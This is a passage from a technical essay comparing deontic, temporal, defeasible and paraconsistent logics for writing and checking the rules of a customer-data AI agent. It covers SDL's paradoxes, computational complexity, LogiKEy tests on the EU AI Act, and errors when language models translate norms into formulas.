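3. O(n ∧ ¬n) (from 1 and 2, by aggregation, which combines two duties into one)
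4. (n ∧ ¬n) → ψ (a logical truth, by explosion)
5. Oψ (from 3 and 4, by RM, the principle that whatever follows logically from a duty is also a duty)

Dropping axiom D, which forbids conflicts, doesn't help, because none of these lines uses it. Without D, the models of SDL can include worlds with no ideal alternatives, where every obligation holds vacuously, including the obligation to delete the logs.

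Forbidding aggregation when the combined duty would be impossible to fulfil would block line 3, but Oψ can still be derived another way. By RM, On yields O(n ∨ ψ). The restriction allows this duty to be combined with O¬n, because the agent can fulfil both by deleting its logs and staying silent. The result is O((n ∨ ψ) ∧ ¬n), and Oψ follows by disjunctive syllogism.

The remedies that do work each give up a different step.

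| Remedy | What it blocks | What the specifier loses |
|---|---|---|
| Drop aggregation entirely | Combining On or O(n ∨ ψ) with O¬n | Useful combinations of duties |
| Restrict inheritance (RM) to permitted actions | Deriving O(n ∨ ψ) from On, and Oψ from O(n ∧ ¬n) | Derived duties, unless she adds permissions |
| Use a paraconsistent logic inside O | Explosion and disjunctive syllogism | Some ordinary inferences between duties |

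Suppose another rule requires the agent to notify the officer or her deputy. Together with rule 6, this should give a duty to notify the deputy, but without aggregation it doesn't. Lou Goble, who studied both kinds of restriction, proposed limiting inheritance instead, so that if φ entails ψ, Oφ yields Oψ only if φ is permitted. This blocks both derivations, because after the export n is not permitted, since O¬n holds, and n ∧ ¬n is never permitted in a logic that keeps RN. The drawback is that, without D, an obligation doesn't imply a permission, so to derive a duty to send a notice from a duty to send an encrypted notice, the specifier has to state separately that sending the encrypted notice is permitted.

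In 1986 da Costa and Walter Carnielli took the third route and built a deontic logic on one of da Costa's paraconsistent systems. It allows O(n ∧ ¬n), but no duty to delete the logs follows, because n ∧ ¬n no longer entails ψ. The duty to notify the deputy is lost here too, unless the specifier adds that n behaves consistently. She can safely assume this, because the agent either sends a notice or doesn't. But if the assumption also applies in the ideal worlds, explosion returns for n, and so do the absurd duties.

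Goble's restriction seems the better choice for a specification like this one, because it leaves reasoning about facts classical and affects only derived duties. A stated priority between rules 4 and 6 determines whether the agent should notify the officer, which none of the three remedies does. It also removes one of the conflicting duties that start the derivation.

### Curry's paradox and self-trust

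A paraconsistent theory can contain a contradiction without proving everything, but this alone does not avoid Löb's theorem, which prevents a consistent agent from trusting all its own proofs. Löb's proof resembles a paradox that Haskell Curry published in 1942, which doesn't need negation. Curry's paradox uses the sentence "If this sentence is true, then φ", where φ can be any statement.

1. C ↔ (C → φ) (the choice of C)
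2. C → (C → φ) (from 1)
3. C → φ (from 2, by contraction, which merges the two uses of C)
4. C (from 3 and 1)
5. φ (from 4 and 3)

Since φ can be anything, a language that can form C and allows these steps proves every statement. None of the five lines uses the inference from p and ¬p to q, so blocking that inference does not stop the proof. In Löb's version, "provable" replaces "true", and contraction occurs where two formulas that begin with □ψ combine into □ψ → □φ. Kamide and Endo's arrow allows every step of Curry's argument, so their logics avoid its conclusion only because a temporal formula cannot refer to itself.

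To escape the argument in a language that allows self-reference, a designer has to weaken the conditional →. Belnap and Dunn's conditional, ¬φ ∨ ψ, blocks the argument because it does not support modus ponens, the inference from φ and φ → ψ to ψ. But an agent needs modus ponens to act on its trust in a successor. Suppose the agent accepts □φ → φ, where φ is "export number 512 breaks no rule", and learns that its successor has proved φ. Without modus ponens, it cannot conclude that the export breaks no rule.

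Giving up contraction is more promising, because the agent can keep modus ponens. Linear logic and some relevant logics lack contraction. But the agent would then have to do all its reasoning about its successor, including the arithmetic, without contraction, and many ordinary proofs use an assumption more than once. Nobody seems to have built a self-trusting agent on such a logic. Having a fixed checker examine each proof is still the simpler solution.

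## How a choice of logic is justified and tested

Each logic handles some of the six rules well and distorts others, so a specifier needs reasons for choosing one. People usually justify a choice by arguing that the logic can express the rules, that it gives the verdicts competent readers expect, that a machine can check it with a tolerable amount of computation, that working tools exist, or that its users can read it.

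### What each reason is worth

Expressive power is the easiest reason to give for choosing a logic, and the weakest. Higher-order logic, which can quantify over properties and functions as well as objects, can define nearly every other logic a specifier might want. LTL can separate lawful runs from unlawful ones under Governatori's invented Privacy Act, but only after a person has worked out what depends on a court order. A more useful test is how much the specifier must rewrite when a rule changes. She can measure this by adding one exception to the export ban and counting the formulas she has to edit.

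Verdicts matter more, and the specifier should collect them before anyone writes a formula, so that the formula can't influence the readers. Governatori did this on a small scale when he put his case to a dozen legal professionals. For the customer-data agent, four runs are enough to eliminate several encodings. The table assumes that rule 4 takes precedence over rule 6.

| Run | Expected verdict | An encoding that fails |
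|---|---|---|
| The agent holds approval and exports nothing | No violation | Permission as an ASP constraint, which rejects the run |
| Unapproved export, notice two steps later | Breaks rule 2 only | SDL, in which rules 2, 3 and 4 contradict the facts |
| Unapproved export, no notice | Breaks rules 2 and 4 | G ¬u alone, which treats a reported breach the same way |
| Disputed approval, notice at the next step | A possible breach, properly reported | Classical logic with both records as premises, which proves any verdict |

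Competent readers sometimes disagree about what a rule means, as they might over whether rule 1 allows reads after a logout. Somebody then has to rewrite the rule, because no logic can settle a question that the rule's author left open.

A specifier needs working tools, but their availability can lead to choosing the wrong logic. Temporal logic is popular partly because good model checkers exist for it, and its popularity is not evidence that it represents permissions well. The formulas must also be readable, because somebody who knows the policy has to approve them. The specifier can also test readability easily, by giving the data-protection officer a formula with an explanation in words and asking her which of several runs break it.

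These reasons often conflict. Carmo and Jones's logic can retain a violated duty while deriving what to do next, but its readers have to learn two meanings of "ought". DeoTEL lets permissions determine duties, but its worst-case complexity is much higher than LTL's and it has no finished tool. A wrong verdict on a clear case should rule a logic out, however quickly that verdict can be computed. Complexity, tools and readability can then decide between the remaining logics.

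### What the checks cost

The table gives the worst case for each logic.

| Logic | Question for the computer | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| LTL | Does every path of a finite model satisfy the formula? | PSPACE-complete |
| CTL | Does a finite model satisfy the formula? | Time proportional to model size times formula length |
| SDL | Can the formula be true in some model? | PSPACE-complete |
| Individual STIT, without temporal operators | Can the formula be true in some model? | NP-complete for one agent, NEXPTIME-complete for several |
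| Group STIT | Can the formula be true in some model? | Undecidable in general |
| Propositional defeasible logic | Which conclusions follow from the rules? | Time proportional to the size of the rule base |
| Belnap and Dunn's four-valued logic | Do the premises entail the conclusion? | coNP-complete |

Sistla and Clarke proved the LTL result in 1985 and published the CTL algorithm with Emerson in 1986. The SDL entry comes from Richard Ladner's 1977 work on modal logics. Balbiani, Herzig and Troquard established the result for individual STIT in 2008, and Herzig and Schwarzentruber proved in the same year that group STIT is undecidable. Michael Maher found the result for defeasible logic in 2001, and Alasdair Urquhart found the one for four-valued entailment in 1990.

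A computer can solve a PSPACE problem using memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the input. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in that class, and every known algorithm for them can take exponential time. A tool that solves them always returns an answer eventually, and often does so immediately. But a few more clauses in a formula can turn seconds into hours, and a faster computer can handle only a few more clauses in the same time. NEXPTIME-complete problems are worse because they provably have no polynomial-time algorithm.

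A tool for an undecidable problem may still solve many cases, but when it has been running for a day, the user can't tell whether it will ever finish.

The rows concern different problems, so they do not form a ranking. For example, checking an SDL formula in a given model is fast, but finding a model is hard. The exponential part of LTL model checking depends on the length of the formula, and the six rules are short. They also use so few letters that none of the decidable entries would be a reason to reject a logic. Computational complexity becomes important for a rulebook that has hundreds of interacting norms or assigns duties to groups.

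### Comparing logics in LogiKEy

In 2020, Christoph Benzmüller, Xavier Parent and Leendert van der Torre proposed LogiKEy, a framework for comparing deontic logics by machine. *Towards Automated Ethical Reasoning* (Lawniczak, 2025) describes its three layers. The bottom layer defines each candidate logic inside higher-order logic, the middle layer contains the norms, and the top layer applies them to particular cases.

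Defining one logic inside another is called embedding. In the embedding of SDL, a formula becomes a function that takes a world and returns true or false. Oφ becomes the function that returns true at a world w if φ returns true at every world that is ideal relative to w. The specifier then works in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant for higher-order logic, where Sledgehammer passes a claim to several automated provers and Nitpick searches for a finite model or counterexample. A comparison takes four steps.

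1. Write the norms and the facts in one of the embedded logics.
2. Ask Nitpick for a model of them, and ask Sledgehammer to prove a falsehood.
3. Ask whether the expected duties follow and whether any absurd ones do.
4. Replace the logic and repeat the tests.

The framework's data-protection example draws on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law. Let p mean that a company processes a customer's data lawfully, and let d mean that the company erases the data.

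1. Op: the company must process the data lawfully.
2. O(p → ¬d): if it does, it must keep them, as its agreement with the customer requires.
3. ¬p → Od: if it doesn't, it must erase them.
4. ¬p: it has processed them unlawfully.

These lines have the same structure as rules 2, 3 and 4 of the customer-data agent, so SDL again yields a contradiction, here between Od and O¬d. Under Carmo and Jones's dyadic logic, the contradiction disappears and the company has a duty to erase the data.

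Higher-order logic is undecidable, so a search can fail to answer the question. Lawniczak points out that questions from a decidable logic such as SDL can still fall within a decidable part of higher-order logic. A more serious limitation is that one failed test can rule a logic out, but a logic that passes every test so far may still fail on a question nobody has asked.

### The EU AI Act in three kinds of logic

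Lawniczak applied the method to the EU's AI Act in a master's thesis at the University of Bamberg, with Benzmüller as one of her supervisors. She worked from the 2021 draft, so some article numbers differ from those in the final law. She found that the draft contains general obligations, exceptions, time limits, vague terms, duties of particular agents, contrary-to-duty obligations and references to what agents believe. She formalised examples of the general obligations, the contrary-to-duty obligations and the duties of particular agents.

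She started with SDL and the prohibited practices in Article 5, which bans police from using real-time biometric identification in public spaces unless it is strictly necessary for one of several listed objectives. SDL has no mechanism for exceptions, so she wrote two formulas, one for systems the ban covers and one for systems the exception covers. A test case for each gave the expected result.

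Her formulas still contain two errors. First, the ban covers only a system that is used for a listed objective without being strictly necessary for it, so it does not cover a system used for any other purpose. Second, a system that is strictly necessary for one objective but is also used for another without being strictly necessary for it triggers both formulas, which contradict each other. A defeasible ban with one exception, stated for each use of a system, would avoid both errors.

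Nitpick did not detect the contradiction because it checked only the axiom of SDL. Lawniczak had entered the rules as abbreviations, which Nitpick does not treat as assumptions. She took Nitpick's result as confirmation that the rules were consistent.

Lawniczak first switched logics at Article 16, which requires providers to ensure that high-risk AI systems meet certain requirements and to inform the authorities if a system doesn't. She added the implicit rule that providers ought not to report a system that meets them. For a system that fails the requirements, SDL produced the usual contradiction, and Sledgehammer proved an absurd claim she had added as a test, that the system ought to kill everyone. With Carmo and Jones's logic, Nitpick found a model, and the duty to inform followed but the duty to kill did not.

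This success is weaker than it looks. Lawniczak wrote every duty in the unconditional form O(φ|⊤) so that she could switch logics without rewriting the rules. She had chosen the logic for its conditional operator O(q|p), but none of her formulas for Article 16 uses it with the system's failure as the condition. The model that Nitpick printed has two worlds. The system meets the requirements in one, and the provider informs the authorities only in the other. Both outcomes are obligatory in this model, and the provider ought to inform the authorities and also ought not to inform them.

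Carmo and Jones's logic allows such a conflict, so the consistency check passed. Lawniczak acknowledges that she did not analyse Nitpick's models in detail. Her tests also did not cover Kjos-Hanssen's absurd duty to get a C when a B is available, which also follows from the axioms in her embedding.

She next looked for a logic that could assign duties to particular agents. She embedded a temporal deontic STIT logic that van Berkel and Lyon published in 2019, but Nitpick found no model of it. Lawniczak suspected that the logic has only infinite models, and this follows from its conditions. No alternative to a world may lie in that world's future, and every world counts as an alternative to itself, so no world lies in its own future. Every world also has a later world, and any world later than that one is also later than the first. In a finite model, a sequence of successively later worlds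 would eventually return to an earlier world, which would then lie in its own future.

When Lawniczak relaxed the STIT logic's condition on alternatives, Nitpick found a model with a single world, but also counterexamples to four of the logic's own principles. She abandoned the logic because Nitpick can handle only finite models, so her choice depended on the tool rather than on the Act. A logic with infinite models can still be useful. LTL, for example, describes infinite traces, which a model checker represents as loops in a finite structure.

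Her remaining attempts added agents to the dyadic logic. The first gave each type of agent its own obligations and a STIT operator whose only axiom is that whatever an agent sees to is true. It handled Article 16, but it applied a duty of "the provider" to every provider, whichever system that provider had built. The operator also does not capture what an agent can guarantee when others act too, which is the main purpose of STIT logic.

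The second version could refer to the provider of a particular system. With this version, Nitpick confirmed consistency only for models with one world, and it ran out of time on Article 16. Lawniczak does not determine the cause, but her search on Article 16 could not have succeeded because she had limited it to one world. In a one-world model, anything false is impossible, and in this logic something impossible cannot be obligatory, so the model cannot contain a violated duty.

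Larger models are also hard to search because the logic specifies, for every set of worlds, which sets are obligatory. For each agent, there are 16 possible combinations with one world, 65,536 with two and about 18 billion billion with three. The axioms exclude many of them, but the search still grows enormously. Lawniczak therefore could no longer check her description of the agents once she had made it more accurate.

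### Translation errors

Lawniczak translated the Act by hand. Using a language model to translate adds another source of error. Dantas and colleagues call specification the bottleneck for safe LLM agents, because on the PDDL benchmark mentioned earlier only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations had the right meaning. They also give seven of their survey's nine main claims the lowest grade of certainty and warn that further studies are likely to produce substantially different figures.

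Norms may cause a particular difficulty. In *Deontological Keyword Bias*, Park, Lee and Choi (2025) asked language models whether sentences with and without words such as "must" and "should" express obligations. People and GPT-4o also rated the strength of the obligation from 0 to 5.

| Sentences | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday situations, no such word | 1.90 | 0.10 |
| Everyday situations, with one | 3.33 | 4.90 |
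| Duties, no such word | 3.11 | 0.30 |
| Duties, with one | 4.17 | 4.95 |

People relied on these words too, but far less. Park and colleagues say in their summary that models judge over 90% of everyday situations to be obligations once such a word is present, but their breakdown by model shows this only for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. The other four range from 54% to 89%. One question they asked was whether a sentence is "deontic", and advice containing "should" arguably is. They found a similar pattern when they asked the stricter question of whether the sentence mandates compliance in all cases. The models are old now, and Park and colleagues report that combining worked examples with reasoning reduces the bias.

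The third row is the most worrying for a specification. Rule 1 ("It never reads a record before the customer has authenticated") contains no "must", so a translator that depends on such words could mistake it for a description of the agent. If the translator then entered it as an assumption, Rule 1 would pass whatever the agent does.

Neither study varied the target logic, so neither shows whether a richer logic would reduce such errors. A richer logic should help where a poorer one lacks an operator. A translator with only LTL has to leave out rule 5 or write something like F e, which turns a permission into a prediction. Xie and colleagues' worry that formal translation loses the difference between "may" and "must" applies mainly to logics like LTL.

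But every additional operator is another thing to misplace. In a logic with both duties and time, a translator could write rule 4 in either of these ways:

- G(u → O F≤3 n): after an unapproved export, the agent has a duty to notify within three steps;
- G(u → F≤3 On): after an unapproved export, a duty to notify arises within three steps.

Under the second formula, the duty may not exist until the third step, and even then it has no deadline. A grammar checker accepts both formulas. Lawniczak's work contains an error of each kind. SDL's lack of exceptions led her to misstate the ban, and she did not use the conditional operator in the dyadic logic.

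A designer can reduce both kinds of error by limiting the translator to a few sentence patterns, such as "never A before B" and "after A, B within n steps", each with a formula that an expert has checked. The translator then chooses a pattern and fills in the letters. Checking the resulting formula against runs with agreed verdicts can reveal a wrong choice, whether a person or a model made it.

### One expressive logic or several simple ones

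A specifier who needs time, duty and exceptions can look for one logic with all three or combine several simpler ones. Marcus Kracht and Frank Wolter showed in the 1990s that, for a wide class of modal logics, a combination of decidable logics stays decidable if no principle connects their operators. But duties and time do need connecting principles, for example that an unfulfilled duty persists until its deadline. Such principles can make reasoning harder. For example, van Berkel and Lyon's logic has infinite models because of a condition that connects an agent's alternatives with time.

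The other option is to use separate tools that exchange results, such as a defeasible prover that derives duties and an LTL monitor that tracks deadlines. Each tool is fast and has been tested on its own, but information can be lost in the exchange.

Suppose the prover derives On after an unapproved export and repeats that conclusion at every step until the agent sends the notice. If the monitor responds each time by replacing its formula with a new "notify within three steps", the deadline moves back a step each time and never arrives, even though both programs are working correctly. The prover should instead report once that the duty has begun.

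Negation can change its meaning at the same point. When the two approval records conflict, a defeasible prover derives neither w nor ¬w. A monitor that treats every letter the prover has not derived as false would record that the agent had no approval, which nobody has established. The letter e can also mean an attempted export in one tool and a completed export in the other.

The most serious loss is the ability to detect conflicts between rules. If one tool holds rule 4 and another holds rule 6, each tool's set of rules is consistent, so neither tool can detect the conflict. The specifier therefore has to translate all the rules into one language at least once before deployment, even if the agent later runs with several tools. The fragment of DeoTEL that reduces to LTL could serve as that language once somebody implements it.

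For a short company policy, several simple logics seem a better choice than a single expressive one. Reasoning in them is fast, working tools exist for them, and the specifier can keep the connections between them few enough to test one by one. A single expressive logic is more attractive when most of the rules mix duties, time and other agents' choices, because the simple logics would then need more connections than there are rules.

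### A choice for each rule

The customer-data agent's specification can be expressed with just defeasible deontic logic for what is forbidden and LTL on finite traces for order and deadlines. One new propositional letter, b, connects the two logics. It is true at the step when the prover first derives a duty to notify for a given export.

| Rule | Choice | Reason | Strongest objection |
|---|---|---|---|
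| 1 | LTL: G(r → a) | A monitor can block the read beforehand | One customer's authentication unlocks another customer's record |
| 2 | Defeasible: ⇒O ¬e | New exceptions leave the ban unchanged | Any new rule can undo an earlier check |
| 3 | LTL: ¬n W b | A gate can hold back a premature notice | If b is wrong, the gate blocks a notice that was due |
| 4 | LTL: G(b → F≤3 n) | It can express the deadline | It cannot cancel the duty if proof of approval turns up |
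| 5 | Defeasible: w ⇝O e | Deleting it changes the verdict on approved exports | It also overrides a later ban on all exports |
| 6 | Defeasible, with a priority between rules 4 and 6 | The company's decision has a line of its own | The letter n covers only the notice |

For rule 1, G(r → a) is stronger than ¬r W a, so an agent that obeys G(r → a) satisfies both readings of the English sentence. Answering the objection requires a variable that ties each record to its customer, which Kekatos and colleagues' first-order formulas could supply.

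Rule 5 can also block bans added later, which is easy to overlook. Suppose the company bans all exports and the specifier adds a second rule, ⇒O ¬e. When the agent holds approval, rule 5 attacks the new ban as it does the old one, so the prover derives no prohibition unless somebody gives the new ban priority over rule 5. In SDL, a consistency check that includes w would have reported the clash. A team that chooses defeasible logic should therefore list every rule that a new one opposes and require a decision on each.

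The prover also needs the repaired version of rule 4 (e, O¬e ⇒O n) to derive the duty that sets b. If the company gives rule 4 priority over rule 6, the prover derives a duty to report the disputed export. This makes b true, and the monitor allows the agent three steps. Meanwhile, the company can keep both approval records in a store that uses Belnap and Dunn's four values, where w stays "both" until somebody settles the dispute.

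If the agent later turns out to have had approval, the notice was a false alarm, which rule 3, as originally written, forbids. The company has to accept such false alarms or resolve the dispute before the deadline. If it gives rule 6 priority instead, b never becomes true, and the formula for rule 3 blocks every notice.

The table contains no STIT operator because a single agent controls the exports. If a second program could export the same data, rule 2 would have to specify who must prevent what, and a logic of agency would be worth the added complexity. An operator for knowledge would extend rule 6 to indirect disclosures. MCMAS could check for these on a model before deployment, without being part of the running system.

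The specifier can then evaluate the four test runs with the combination, deleting one rule at a time to see whether any verdict changes. Deleting rule 5, for example, turns an approved export into a violation. Rule 6 has no effect in this encoding, because rule 4 has priority over it and no other letter represents telling somebody outside the response team. For rule 6 to have an effect, the specifier needs another letter, m, for telling any outsider except the officer, and the rule u ⇒O ¬m.
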